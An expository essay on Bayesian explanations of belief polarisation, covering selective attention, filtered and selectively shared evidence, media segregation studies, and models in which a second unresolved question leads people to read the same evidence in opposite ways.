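Dorst published "Ideological Bayesians" on his blog in February 2024. He uses "ideological" to mean having habits of attention that make some things more noticeable than others, whether or not politics is involved. He argues that nobody can update on everything in view. His example is a video in which an exercise ball vanishes from a room. Viewers who notice this tend to miss about a dozen other changes, such as lights appearing on a Christmas tree. People cannot choose all their questions about a scene in advance, so they have to choose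 some after seeing it.

In his example, Professor Polder's comments are aggressive half the time and, independently, insightful half the time, so the four possible kinds of comment are equally common. Polder's critics and fans know these proportions and apply Bayes' rule to what they notice, but each person notices only one fact about each comment. Critics notice aggression whenever it occurs, and otherwise notice whether the comment is insightful. Fans notice insight whenever it occurs, and otherwise notice whether the comment is aggressive.

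| Comment | Critic notices | Critic's credence that it was aggressive | Fan notices | Fan's credence that it was aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive and insightful | Aggressive | 1 | Insightful | 0.5 |
| Aggressive only | Aggressive | 1 | Aggressive | 1 |
| Insightful only | Insightful | 0.5 | Insightful | 0.5 |
| Neither | Not insightful | 0.5 | Not aggressive | 0 |
| Average | | 0.75 | | 0.5 |

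When a comment is aggressive, a critic is certain that it is. Otherwise she notices only whether it is insightful, so the probability she assigns to aggression stays at 0.5. After 100 comments, she estimates on average that 75 were aggressive, while a fan correctly estimates 50. For insight, fans estimate 75 on average and critics correctly estimate 50.

Their disagreement about particular claims can be much sharper. Dorst calls Polder "rather aggressive" if more than 55 of the 100 comments were aggressive. Everyone starts about 14% confident that Polder meets this definition. In Dorst's simulation, a representative critic ends up more than 99% confident and a representative fan about 10% confident. More comments do not reduce the disagreement, because the average estimates stay at 75% and 50% however many there are.

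Critics and fans diverge on the number of aggressive comments, since only the critics' estimate changes. They polarise when the question combines aggression and insight. Critics come to think that Polder is aggressive more often than he is insightful, and fans come to think the reverse. Both groups begin with identical opinions and differ only in what they notice. The model therefore shows how habits of attention can create opposing camps, but not why people who already dislike someone would acquire the critics' habit.

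The critics' error would be worse if they did not know how often Polder is aggressive and estimated it from the comments they noticed. After 100 comments, a typical critic has noticed about 50 aggressive ones and no non-aggressive ones. If she treated these as a random sample, she would conclude that he is almost always aggressive.

### A weaker habit

Dorst also considers critics who are only somewhat more likely to notice aggression than its absence. When a comment is aggressive, they notice this 90% of the time and otherwise notice whether it is insightful. When it is not aggressive, they are equally likely to notice either fact. Their average credence in aggression is then:

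- 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 for an aggressive comment;
- 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for one that is not aggressive.

The two kinds of comment are equally common, so the overall average is 0.60. Fans with the corresponding habit about insight still average 0.50 for aggression. The gap between critics and fans has fallen from 25 comments in every hundred to 10. But a critic whose observations match these averages is still about 95% confident that Polder is "rather aggressive", compared with about 9% for a similar fan.

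More generally, suppose critics check for aggression with probability a when a comment is aggressive and with probability n when it is not. Their average credence is then 0.5 + (a - n)/4. This equals the true rate of 0.5 only if a = n, that is, if whether they check does not depend on what they would find. Dorst conjectures that almost any correlation between what people ask and what is true will have similar effects. This follows from the formula in his two-question example, but he has not proved it in general.

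### Correcting for a habit of attention

The critics' average credence rises from 0.5 to 0.75, so they violate the martingale property even though they use Bayes' rule. Standard results assume that an agent's evidence is the true answer to a question that stays the same whatever happens, such as how a coin landed. A critic instead answers either "Was it aggressive?" or "Was it insightful?", depending on the comment.

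Vaccari's bettors also look more closely in some cases than in others, but they decide when to do so using only the first part of the report, which they have already read and taken into account. A critic's attention, by contrast, depends on a fact she may not have registered. She violates the requirement of total evidence because she ignores what she could learn from her own attention.

If the critic knew about her habit, she could correct for it. In the first version of the model, when she finds herself thinking about whether a comment was insightful, she can infer that it was not aggressive, because she would have noticed the aggression instead. Her credence in aggression should then fall to 0, which returns her average to 0.5. In the weaker version, 30% of comments lead her to notice insight or its absence. One in six of these is aggressive, so she should lower her credence in aggression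 from 0.5 to 0.17, which again returns her average to 0.5.

Dorst gives two reasons for thinking that real people cannot do this. Habits of attention mostly operate below the level of awareness, so they are hard to detect. And people who cannot take in all their evidence about Polder will probably also miss the evidence about their own reactions, because taking it in would require asking yet another question. He thinks that critics and fans would still disagree after learning that they disagreed. Aumann's agreement theorem does not rule this out, since it too assumes that each person always answers the same question. Dorst says he has no proof that the mechanism helps explain lasting disagreement among intelligent and careful people, and he calls the idea a hunch.

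The first reason is plausible, but people don't need to know their habits exactly to benefit from correcting for them. Suppose a critic with the weaker habit thinks she notices 80% of aggressive comments, when she really notices 90%. She then gives a credence of 0.29 to aggression when she has noticed something else, and her overall average is 0.54. Her rough guess removes nearly two-thirds of the error. She does need to know which way her attention is biased, and she might learn that by talking to one of Polder's fans.

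Dorst called the model a work in progress and does not appear to have published a fuller version. The MIT News article *Why rationality can push people in different directions* reported in March 2025 that he was writing a book with chapters on confirmation bias and polarisation. His main published account, *Rational Polarization*, attributes polarisation to ambiguous evidence instead of limited attention.

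## Filtered evidence when the filter is known and when it is not

The critics and fans in Dorst's model filter their own evidence through what they notice. Often someone or something else does the filtering, such as an editor, a friend or a social media algorithm. Two people who see opposite halves of the same evidence will agree if they know exactly how the filter works, but their beliefs can end up far apart if they don't.

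### Ten tosses seen from two sides

Suppose again that a coin is either fair or lands heads 70% of the time, and that Ann and Ben both start with a credence of 0.5 that it is biased. Someone tosses it ten times out of their sight and gets five heads and five tails. Ann sees only the heads, and Ben sees only the tails.

If both take what they see at face value, Ann multiplies her odds by 1.4 five times, which raises them from 1 to 5.38 and her credence to 0.84. Ben multiplies his odds by 0.6 five times, which lowers them to 0.078 and his credence to 0.07. They have polarised, although they began in complete agreement.

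If both know the rule and the number of tosses, Ann can work out that the five tosses she did not see landed tails, so she also multiplies her odds by 0.6 five times. Her odds become 5.38 × 0.078 = 0.42, and her credence is 0.29. Ben works out that his five missing tosses were heads and arrives at the same credence. Both credences are below 0.5 because the biased coin would land heads about seven times in ten, so five heads in ten is evidence that the coin is fair.

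The general correction for a known filter is to ask how probable it was that the filter would show this evidence:

likelihood ratio = P(filter shows E | H) / P(filter shows E | not-H)

To find each probability, we list every set of results that could have produced E, multiply the probability of each set under the hypothesis by the probability that the filter would turn it into E, and add the products. Ann's filter shows her five heads whenever ten tosses produce exactly five heads. The probability of that result is 0.103 with the biased coin and 0.246 with the fair one, which again gives a ratio of 0.42. A random sample needs no correction because its filter picks tosses without regard to how they landed, so the filter's factor is the same under both hypotheses and cancels out of the ratio.

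Ann's filter loses no information, because any toss that was not a head must have been a tail. Other filters lose information even when people fully understand them. If Ann's source told her only whether there was at least one head, she would learn almost nothing from hearing that there was.

### Uncertainty about the filter

Suppose Ann and Ben know the rule but think it equally likely that there were six tosses or ten. Five heads in six tosses would be good evidence of bias, while five in ten would be evidence against it. Averaged over the two possibilities, the probability that Ann sees five heads is 0.203 with the biased coin and 0.170 with the fair one, so her credence in bias rises to 0.54. Ben sees five tails, which is evidence against bias in either case, so his credence falls to 0.25.

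They have polarised again, and this time neither has made a mistake. They have different evidence, and each has drawn the right conclusion from it. They can easily resolve the disagreement by telling each other what they saw. Both will then know that there were ten tosses and move to 0.29.

The rule can be uncertain too. Suppose Ann knows that there were ten tosses, but not how the five heads she sees were selected. Her source may have shown her all the heads, or it may have picked five tosses at random that all happened to be heads. Ben has the same doubt about his five tails.

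| What Ann and Ben know or assume | Ann, who sees five heads | Ben, who sees five tails |
|---|---|---|
| Both take what they see at face value | 0.84 | 0.07 |
| Ten tosses, 90% likely to be a random selection | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Ten tosses, 50% likely to be a random selection | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| The rule, but six or ten tosses equally likely | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| The rule and the number of tosses | 0.29 | 0.29 |

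They also learn something about the source from what they see. If they begin with a credence of 0.5 that it is selective, Ann's rises to 0.64 and Ben's to 0.91, because five random tosses would rarely all be tails with either coin. But someone who initially trusts the source will lose only some of that trust after seeing a suspiciously uniform report.

Most real filters let through some evidence on each side. Suppose the coin is fair and Ann watches a long series of tosses through such a filter, but treats what she sees as a random sample. She will become certain that the coin is biased if more than 60.3% of the tosses she sees are heads, which happens if the filter passes heads at more than 1.52 times the rate of tails. With a weaker filter, she will still learn that the coin is fair.

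That margin of safety is smaller when each toss is weaker evidence about which coin it was. If the biased coin landed heads only 55% of the time, a filter that passed heads at 1.11 times the rate of tails would be enough to mislead her.

### Enke's experiment on selection neglect

Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, tested whether people correct for a filter when they know exactly how it works. The experiment took place in a laboratory at the University of Bonn and had four steps:

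1. A computer drew six numbers, with repeats allowed, from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. The participant's task was to estimate their average.
2. She saw one of the six and guessed whether the average was above or below 100.
3. A computerised source showed her all the remaining numbers on the side she had guessed. If there were fewer than three, it added random numbers from the other side to make three.
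4. She gave her estimate, and the closer it was to the true average, the more she could earn.

The 74 participants in this condition could not begin until they had correctly answered questions about the source's rule. To correct for the filter, a participant who guessed "above" should count each missing number as 70, because it must be 50, 70 or 90. A participant who guessed "below" should count it as 130. Another 38 people, the control group, saw the same numbers with a 70 or a 130 on the screen in place of each missing one, so they had the same information without having to infer any of it.

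In one round the numbers were 150, 110, 150, 110, 50 and 90, which average 110. Participants first saw a 150. Those who guessed "above" then saw 110, 150 and 110, while the source held back the 50 and the 90. The four visible numbers average 130, and counting each of the two hidden numbers as 70 gives the correct average of 110. The median estimate was 110 in the control group and 120 among those who had to make the correction themselves.

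Someone who started from the 50 in the same set of six numbers and guessed "below" would have seen the 90 and two of the four high numbers. The numbers she saw would have averaged about 100. Two people who ignored the missing numbers would have estimated 130 and 100, each leaning towards their own first guess.

Enke measures the error on a scale from 0, for a correct estimate, to 1, for averaging the visible numbers. The average error was 0.49 with the filter, but few people were consistently near the middle of the scale. Enke classified 224 people across three versions of the filtered task, and about 60% fitted one of the two extremes best. Of the 150 who were not approximately correct, 51 (23% of the whole group) ignored the missing numbers entirely. Many of the others were inconsistent from round to round. In the control group, 80% were best described as correct.

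A reminder to pay attention to the numbers the source had not shown cut the average error from 0.50 to 0.30 and the median from 0.50 to 0.10. Easier arithmetic also reduced the error. Enke compared three versions of the task in which every number missing for someone who guessed "above" was a 70, so correcting for the missing numbers was equally easy in all three. The hardest version had six draws and awkward visible numbers such as 104 and 148. Using simpler numbers lowered the error by 0.2 to 0.3, and so did cutting the draws from six to two while keeping the awkward numbers.

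Feedback after each of the early rounds made no difference. In an earlier set of similar experiments, participants could revise their estimates after seeing those of two other people who had done the same task, but they mostly kept their original estimates.

Enke concludes that many people never think of the missing numbers. When he asked directly, almost 80% of participants correctly stated the average of the numbers above 100 and the average of those below it, so most could do the calculation. In another version, the source randomly chose which numbers to show. Many people still averaged only the visible numbers, although they could have counted each missing one as 100. Selection neglect may therefore be part of a more general habit of ignoring information that people can't see.

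Correcting for a filter is probably harder outside the laboratory, where nobody explains the rule or checks that people have understood it. But someone who has read a partisan newspaper for years may be more alert to its slant than Enke's participants were to the filter in a program they had just encountered.

Other experiments have found the same tendency. In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) report strong evidence of selection neglect in an investment game where people learn from others' results. The neglect was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated. In an experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin on voluntary disclosure, people were too trusting when a sender chose to reveal nothing, though they did not ignore the silence altogether.

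### Friends who share news selectively

Bowen, Dmitriev and Galperti (2023) show in *Learning from Shared News* that people can form badly mistaken beliefs even when they know about a filter and misjudge it only slightly.

In their model, either A or B is true. In each period, each person receives a piece of news with probability γ, and the news points to the truth with probability q > 0.5. People can pass their news on to friends. Some friends share everything, some share only news that favours A, and some share only news that favours B. Nobody invents or alters news, and everyone knows which kind of friend each person is.

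A friend's silence is therefore evidence. If a friend who shares only pro-A news says nothing, the friend has received either news for B or no news. Someone who knows γ can weigh this silence correctly. Bowen and colleagues show that this person's expected posterior then equals their prior, and that they learn the truth in the long run, however one-sided their friends are.

People in the model underestimate γ, the probability that their friends receive news, so they attribute too many silences to a lack of news. They otherwise apply Bayes' rule correctly.

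For example, suppose B is true, γ is 0.95 and Ann thinks it is 0.855, which is 10% too low. She has a friend who shares only news that supports A. The table shows how Ann interprets that friend and how her odds on A change over 100 periods in which the friend speaks exactly as often as expected.

| | News is right 51% of the time | News is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Periods in which the friend shares news for A | 46.6% | 38.0% |
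| What a piece of news for A does to Ann's odds | × 1.04 | × 1.50 |
| What silence should do to them | × 0.964 | × 0.694 |
| What Ann thinks silence should do | × 0.971 | × 0.740 |
| Correct change after 100 periods | × 0.93 | × 0.0007 |
| Ann's change after 100 periods | × 1.30 | × 0.04 |

Ann learns more slowly than she should when news is right 60% of the time, but she still moves towards the truth, whereas she moves away from it when news is right only 51% of the time. As q, the probability that news is right, approaches 0.5, the amount Ann can learn from her friend shrinks with the square of q − 0.5, while her error about silence shrinks only in proportion to q − 0.5. When q is close enough to 0.5, the error therefore outweighs what she learns.

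Three conditions must hold for someone to become certain of a falsehood in this model:

- she reads too little into silence, by however small an amount;
- more of her selective friends favour the false answer than favour the true one;
- the quality of news, q, is below a threshold that depends on the other two.

If the quality of news is above the threshold, or if her selective friends are evenly balanced, she learns the truth in the long run. Otherwise, she becomes certain of whatever most of them favour, even if it is false. When the quality of news is below the threshold, two people whose selective friends lean in opposite directions become certain of opposite answers, and more news only makes this happen sooner.

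The threshold rises with the size of the misperception and with the imbalance among selective friends, and it falls with the number of friends who share everything. These are the thresholds for two groups of friends when γ is 0.95:

| Friends | γ judged 10% too low | γ judged 50% too low | Silence ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 share only one side, 16 only the other, 16 everything | 50.7% | 53.0% | 55.4% |
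| 10 share only one side, no others | 54.5% | 72.8% | 91.7% |

The larger group comes from a simulation that Bowen and colleagues offer as evidence that even small misperceptions can matter. They assume that people underestimate γ by 10% and set the quality of news below the threshold, so their simulated news is right only 50.2% or 50.5% of the time. The slight misperception has dramatic effects there because the news is barely better than guesswork. News of reasonable quality would mislead people only if they neglected silence much more or had much more one-sided friends. Enke's results make serious neglect plausible, at least for a minority.

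Another weakness is that people in the model never discover their mistake. Ann's unselective friends share news in 95% of periods, while she expects 85.5%, and anyone who kept count would eventually notice the difference. Bowen and colleagues accept that their results may not hold if people learn the true γ. They defend the assumption by citing experiments, including Enke's and the one on voluntary disclosure, in which people kept neglecting selection despite feedback.

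The model also predicts that a larger network can stop Ann from learning the truth, because her threshold rises if she makes more friends of every kind in the same proportions. Better news can also increase polarisation at first. If most people are wrong, a small improvement corrects some of them and divides the population more evenly.

News summaries can help, because the majority verdict of several reports is more reliable than any one of them. If each report is right 50.5% of the time, the majority of three is right 50.75% of the time, which is just above the simulation's threshold of 50.7%.

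Bowen and colleagues also apply the model to American opinion on climate change. In Gallup surveys, 46% of both Democrats and Republicans said in 1997 that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2021 the figures were 82% and 29%. In a simulation where networks grow halfway through, to represent the spread of social media, about 80% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans end up agreeing. The model can therefore produce such a pattern, but Bowen and colleagues chose the parameters with the survey results in mind. The result also depends on news about the climate being only about half a percentage point better than chance.

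### How strong real filters are

In the model, the balance of a person's sources matters, and researchers have measured that balance in several ways. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline*, use an isolation index. For each news outlet, they calculate the share of conservatives among its conservative and liberal users. They then average these shares across the outlets each person uses. The index is the average for conservatives minus the average for liberals. It is 100 percentage points if the two groups never use the same outlet and 0 if they use the same outlets equally.

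In 2009 the average was 60.6% for conservatives who read news online and 53.1% for liberals, which gives an index of 7.5. The researchers used surveys to calculate the same index for other media and for people's social contacts.

| Source of news or contact | Isolation index |
|---|---|
| Broadcast television news | 1.8 |
| Cable television news | 3.3 |
| Internet news | 7.5 |
| National newspapers | 10.4 |
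| People at work | 16.8 |
| Family | 24.3 |
| Trusted friends | 30.3 |

Even readers of strongly partisan websites often visited other sites too. Visitors to the site of Rush Limbaugh, a conservative radio host, were more likely than the typical reader of online news to have visited the *New York Times* site.

By this measure, friends are a much stronger filter than the internet was in 2009, which suits a model based on friends. But the figures for social contacts come from people's own reports of how many strong liberals and strong conservatives they know. The index also measures only who uses an outlet, not what they read there. *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* argues that studies comparing whole websites understate segregation, because liberals and conservatives may read different articles on the same site.

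Social media has since become a more important source of news. González-Bailón and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, analysed data on 208 million American users around the 2020 election. They found high ideological segregation in political news. It was greater in what users saw than in what they could have seen, and greater still in what they clicked on or shared. A letter to *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), accepts that segregation was substantial but disputes that Facebook's algorithm increased it.

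Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, looked at everything that American adults saw on Facebook in the summer of 2020, not just news. The median user got 50.4% of it from friends, pages and groups on their own side of politics and 14.7% from the other side. Only 20.6% of users got more than three-quarters of what they saw from their own side. Political content made up 6.9% of what the median user saw.

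They then ran an experiment on 23,377 users who had agreed to take part. For three months around the election, Facebook gave less prominence to like-minded sources in the feeds of a randomly chosen half. Like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of what the treated group saw, compared with 53.7% for the control group, and sources from the other side supplied 27.9%, compared with 20.7%. The ratio of like-minded to opposing content was 1.3 in the treated group and 2.6 in the control group.

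This had no measurable effect on any of eight main outcomes, including hostility to the other party, ideological extremity and belief in false claims about the election. Nyhan and colleagues can rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations in either direction. They also found no effect in any of the subgroups they had planned to examine, such as people with extreme views.

The result is strong evidence that making feeds less one-sided for a few months does not reduce polarisation. It is less informative about whether one-sided feeds caused any polarisation in the first place. Participants had often used Facebook for years, and in Bowen and colleagues' model someone who is already nearly certain would not change her mind quickly. People also get information from many places besides Facebook. Nyhan and colleagues add that increasing like-minded content might have a larger effect than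 reducing it, but for ethical reasons they did not test this.

Debates about social media can also overlook how segregated people's lives are offline. *The relationship between offline partisan geographical segregation and online partisan segregation* (2025) starts from this point and uses voter records for 180 million Americans. It matches voters to their Twitter accounts and compares how isolated they are among fellow partisans where they live and in their online networks.

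Danenberg cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 67% of Americans said that partisans disagree about basic facts mainly because they interpret the same information differently, rather than because of filters. These respondents may be wrong about the cause, especially if they rarely think about information they have not seen. But a filter on incoming news cannot explain why two people who have read the same report draw opposite conclusions from it.

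## Evidence that bears on a second question

Two people can agree on what a report would mean in every possible situation and still draw opposite conclusions from it, because they disagree about which situation they are in. In the earlier example of the coin with a crest on one face, Ann and Ben agreed that heads would be evidence of bias, but Ann was sure the crest was heads and Ben was sure it was tails.

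Let H be the claim in dispute and v a possible answer to some second question. The probability of the evidence E under H is then an average over those answers:

P(E|H) = sum over v of P(E|H, v) × P(v|H)

Ann and Ben may agree on every P(E|H, v), the probability of the evidence under each combination of answers. If they disagree about P(v|H), they will still have different likelihood ratios for H. The theorem that two people cannot polarise over a yes-or-no question assumes a shared likelihood ratio, so it does not apply to them.

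### A failed policy

When a government policy fails, some citizens want to reverse it and others want more of it. Dixit and Weibull's *Political polarization* (2007) offers a Bayesian explanation. A failure suggests that the policy was wrong, but it may not show whether the policy went too far or not far enough.

The earlier example about the best tax rate illustrates this. Suppose the current rate is 30% and the evidence is that it has failed, which is four times as probable if the best rate is 20% or 40% as it is if the best rate is 30%. Before the failure, Carla and Dan both thought 30% was the most likely answer, with a credence of 0.50. Afterwards, Carla has a credence of 0.64 in 20% and Dan has a credence of 0.64 in 40%, so she wants a cut and he wants a rise.

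Neither has learned anything about whether the rate should go up or down. Before the failure, Carla thought a cut was four times as likely to be right as a rise (0.40 against 0.10), and she still does (0.64 against 0.16). Dan's view is the reverse. They always disagreed about the direction, but this had no practical effect while both thought the present rate was probably right.

Dixit and Weibull claimed more than this. They defined polarisation as a shift of two people's whole distributions of credence in opposite directions, and they proved that it cannot happen if higher signals always favour higher answers. A failure favours both ends of the scale, so their proof does not rule out polarisation after a failure. But Baliga and colleagues pointed out that only the averages move apart in Dixit and Weibull's examples. The formal claim therefore fails, but the explanation of the opposite demands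 still holds, because those demands depend on which option each person now thinks best.

### Which structures allow opposite movement

Jern and colleagues worked out when a second question can push two Bayesians in opposite directions on a yes-or-no question. They use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with a point for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another that depends on it. A table gives the probability of each variable's values, given the values of the variables that point to it. Jern and colleagues assume that the two people agree on the arrows and the tables, except that they may disagree about the probabilities of the roots, which are the variables with no arrows pointing to them.

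They consider eight networks containing a hypothesis H, some data D and at most one other variable V. In five of the eight, every path from a root to the data passes through H, and two people's beliefs about H cannot move in opposite directions. For example, two doctors might disagree about how likely a disease is because they disagree about a patient's family history. But if the history affects the test result only through the disease, they will give the result the same likelihood ratio.

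The other three networks contain a path to the data that bypasses H:

- H and V both influence the data. High cholesterol might suggest one disease in a patient with low blood sugar and another in a patient with high blood sugar, so doctors who disagree about the blood sugar will read the same test in opposite ways.
- V influences both H and the data, and H has no influence of its own on the data. Opposite movement then requires V to have more than two possible values.
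- V influences both H and the data, and H also influences the data.

Any of these three networks can also make two people's beliefs move towards each other, which the first five cannot do. Many psychologists had thought that such convergence was sometimes rational but that polarisation never was. Jern and colleagues show that a network that permits either convergence or polarisation also permits the other.

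Jern and colleagues also generated random probabilities for the three networks, with 20,000 trials in each simulation. The two simulated people moved apart in opposite directions in 4.8% to 11.7% of trials, so the effect does not need finely tuned probabilities. But it may often be tiny, because they counted any trial in which both credences shifted by more than 0.00001.

### Two accounts of the death-penalty experiment

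Jern and colleagues offer two Bayesian accounts of the 1979 experiment in which students read one study on each side. In one, the second question is whether the expert consensus favours deterrence.

Suppose Carla has a credence of 0.8 that the death penalty deters murder, and Dan has a credence of 0.2. Each thinks the experts probably disagree with them, so Carla's credence that the expert consensus favours deterrence is 0.2 and Dan's is 0.8. Both believe that a study has a 90% chance of reaching the right answer if the consensus is correct, but only a 50% chance if it is mistaken, because researchers' bias then offsets the effect of the truth.

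| Evidence | Carla's credence in deterrence | Dan's credence in deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| One study for deterrence | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| One study against it | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| One of each | 0.88 | 0.12 |

Either study alone moves both Carla and Dan towards its finding, but the two together polarise them, because conflicting results suggest that the experts are wrong. The chance that the first study supports deterrence and the second opposes it is 0.25 if the expert consensus is mistaken and only 0.09 if it is correct. Carla thinks the experts reject deterrence, so the conflict makes her more confident in it, while Dan thinks they accept it and becomes less confident.

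This result depends on each camp thinking that the experts oppose it. Jern and colleagues compare this to the false uniqueness effect, a tendency to expect people in other groups not to share one's beliefs. But the 1979 researchers had asked students whether they thought the research supported their views, and then picked those with strong and consistent opinions. Many of these students probably thought that the experts agreed with them. If Carla and Dan each think the experts agree with them, and the other numbers stay the same, the conflicting studies bring their beliefs closer together, to 0.69 and 0.31.

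The second account explains polarisation without any belief about experts. Suppose the deterrent effect has four possible strengths, from very weak to very strong, and people call the death penalty effective if the strength is one of the top two. Carla's credences, from weakest to strongest, are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, while Dan's are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. A study reports the true strength 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. After one study reports a very weak effect and another a very strong one, Carla's credence that the death penalty is effective rises from 0.80 to 0.85, and Dan's falls from 0.20 to 0.15.

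As with the failed policy, the evidence favours both ends of a scale and the two people lean towards different ends. Carla's credence in a very weak effect has also risen, from 0.10 to 0.13, so her belief about the strength has not moved up as a whole. She and Dan polarise only because the question groups four answers into two.

Both accounts reproduce most of the sequence of changes that the students reported. The exception is that supporters who read the favourable study first became slightly more convinced of deterrence after reading the unfavourable one, whereas both accounts predict that they would become less convinced. The original article did not report how much the answers varied, so this increase may have been due to chance.

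### The diagnosis experiment

Nobody knows what the 1979 students assumed about experts or strengths. Jern and colleagues therefore designed a task in which they could supply the participants' background beliefs. In the task, a patient has one of four diseases, two of them "allozedic" and two "hypozedic", and the treatment depends only on the type of disease.

In their illustration, a doctor has credences of 0.40 and 0.25 in the two hypozedic diseases and 0.30 and 0.05 in the two allozedic ones. A test names the true disease 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. She receives two conflicting results.

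| What the two tests indicate | Her credence that the disease is hypozedic |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.65 |
| The commoner hypozedic disease and the rarer allozedic one | 0.82 |
| The rarer hypozedic disease and the commoner allozedic one | 0.50 |
| One result for each type, naming no disease | 0.65 |

In the second row, the tests cannot both be right, and the one indicating a very rare disease is probably wrong. The doctor distrusts it because of her prior, so she becomes more confident in the diagnosis she already favoured. A colleague with the opposite credences would become equally confident in the opposite diagnosis.

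"Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization", which reported the 1979 experiment, accepts that people may distrust a study because it conflicts with a well-founded belief, but objects to letting evidence discounted in this way strengthen the same belief. The doctor does this while following Bayes' rule throughout. The objection does apply if she discards the unlikely result altogether, because her credence would then rise to 0.90.

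Jern and colleagues recruited 417 people through Mechanical Turk. Participants saw a chart of how many of 1,000 earlier patients had each disease, with larger differences than in the illustration. They rated how certain they were about the type of disease, saw two conflicting test results, and rated their certainty again. They were randomly assigned to conditions in which the results should have raised their certainty, lowered it or left it unchanged. Before the second rating, some participants also had to say which test was more likely to be accurate.

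Among those who answered this extra question, 43% became more certain when the results should have made them more certain, compared with 22% of the control group, whose certainty should not have changed. When the results should have made them less certain, 63% became less certain, compared with 39% of the control group. Without the extra question, both differences from the control group were still statistically significant. But in that version, 40% of the people who should have become more certain became less certain, which was the most common response.

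People's background beliefs therefore influenced which way they moved, although many moved the wrong way. The experiment tests only half of polarisation, because every participant's chart favoured the same side of the rating scale and there were no opposing camps. The diseases were also fictitious, so the results are weak evidence of how people treat evidence on questions they care about.

### From pairs to populations

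Benoît and Dubra judge a Bayesian account by whether it can explain population polarisation, in which the people who already believe a claim are the ones who read the evidence as supporting it. Their explanation is that people formed their opinions from earlier evidence of the same kind.

Suppose everyone in a crowd has a credence of 0.5 that the coin with the crest is biased towards heads. Half are sure that the crest is on the heads side, and the other half are sure that it is on the tails side. The coin lands crest up, which moves the first half to 0.58 and the second to 0.38. A researcher who arrives now will find a group of believers and a group of sceptics. If the coin lands crest up again, the believers' credence rises to 0.66 and the sceptics' falls to 0.26. The whole population has polarised, although nobody has favoured evidence because it suited an existing opinion.

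Benoît and Dubra call a piece of evidence equivocal if it supports the claim under one answer to the second question and counts against it under another. Two pieces of evidence are similar, roughly, if the second question affects their meaning in the same direction. Benoît and Dubra prove that a population of experts who have all seen the same earlier evidence will polarise completely if and only if the new evidence is equivocal and similar to the old. Complete polarisation means that everyone whose credence is above some level becomes more confident in the claim, and everyone below that level becomes less confident.

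In their death-penalty example, the second question is why some places adopt the penalty. If they adopt it because murder is rising, the murder rate would rise in 80% of them without the penalty. If they adopt it for unrelated political reasons, the rate would rise in only 10%. If the penalty deters murder, it will reverse one in ten of these increases; otherwise it will have no effect. A study of two places that adopted the penalty then finds that murder rose in one and fell in the other.

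If places adopt the penalty because murder is rising, one increase out of two is fewer than expected, and the study favours deterrence with a likelihood ratio of 1.26. If they adopt it for political reasons, one increase out of two is more than expected, and the ratio is 0.91. Everyone begins with a credence of 0.5 in deterrence but has different private information about why places adopt the penalty.

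| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Initial credence that places adopt it because murder is rising | 17.1% | 1.3% |
| Credence in deterrence after one mixed study | 50.1% | 47.9% |
| Credence in deterrence after a second mixed study | 53.0% | 46.2% |

The first study divides people into two groups, and the second widens the gap between them. It raises the credence of everyone who was above 48.5% beforehand and lowers the credence of everyone who was below.

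Two people can polarise in another way that does not extend to believers and sceptics in general. Suppose the second study finds that murder rose in both places. This counts against deterrence whatever the reasons for adoption, but it also suggests that places adopt the penalty because murder is rising. The first study led A to think deterrence more likely if that explanation is true, so her credence in deterrence rises slightly to 50.2%, while B's falls to 47.7%. But people whose credence starts above 51% or below 47% all lower it.

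### The false alarm and the schoolgirl

Benoît and Dubra apply this theory to an experiment that the psychologist Scott Plous published in 1991. He grouped people by whether they thought nuclear deterrence made the United States safer or less safe. Everyone then read about a real incident in which a false alarm put American forces on heightened readiness for nuclear war for three minutes, until officials recognised the mistake. Each group became more convinced of its original view.

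The second question is whether a system's safety depends more on avoiding breakdowns or on having good safeguards. Most participants already knew about the incident. Those who still favoured deterrence probably cared more about safeguards, so a fuller description of safeguards working would reassure them further. Those who cared more about breakdowns would already have opposed deterrence, and the same description would alarm them further.

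Plous asked people directly whether the safeguards or the breakdown mattered more to them. Those who chose the safeguards moved towards thinking that deterrence is safe, and those who chose the breakdown moved the other way, as the theory requires. People highly involved in the issue, who presumably knew more of the existing evidence, also polarised strongly.

This agreement is not conclusive, because the causation could run the other way. In *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, an earlier draft of their article, Benoît and Dubra (2016) describe Plous's interpretation: people decide that safeguards are what count because they want to go on believing in deterrence. Plous also found that opponents of nuclear energy tended to consider the Chernobyl accident relevant to the United States. He took this as a sign of bias, but people who consider the accident relevant have a good reason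 to become opponents.

Darley and Gross's experiment, in which people watched a video of a schoolgirl, fits the theory less well. The video widened the gap in estimated reading level between people who thought she was rich and people who thought she was poor, from 0.39 of a grade to 0.96. Benoît and Dubra point out that the groups polarised on only four of the eight measures: the three academic subjects and one of the five personal traits, which included motivation and maturity. Most papers citing the experiment leave this out.

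Darley and Gross assigned the girl's background at random, so participants' earlier evidence did not determine which group they were in. Benoît and Dubra therefore say the experiment does not test their theory. They suggest the girl's background could be the second question. If a child at a poor school needs exceptional concentration to do well and a child at a rich school needs only adequate concentration, the same adequate performance counts against the first child and in favour of the second. This would make the judgements consistent with Bayes' rule, but it is a conjecture about what participants believed.

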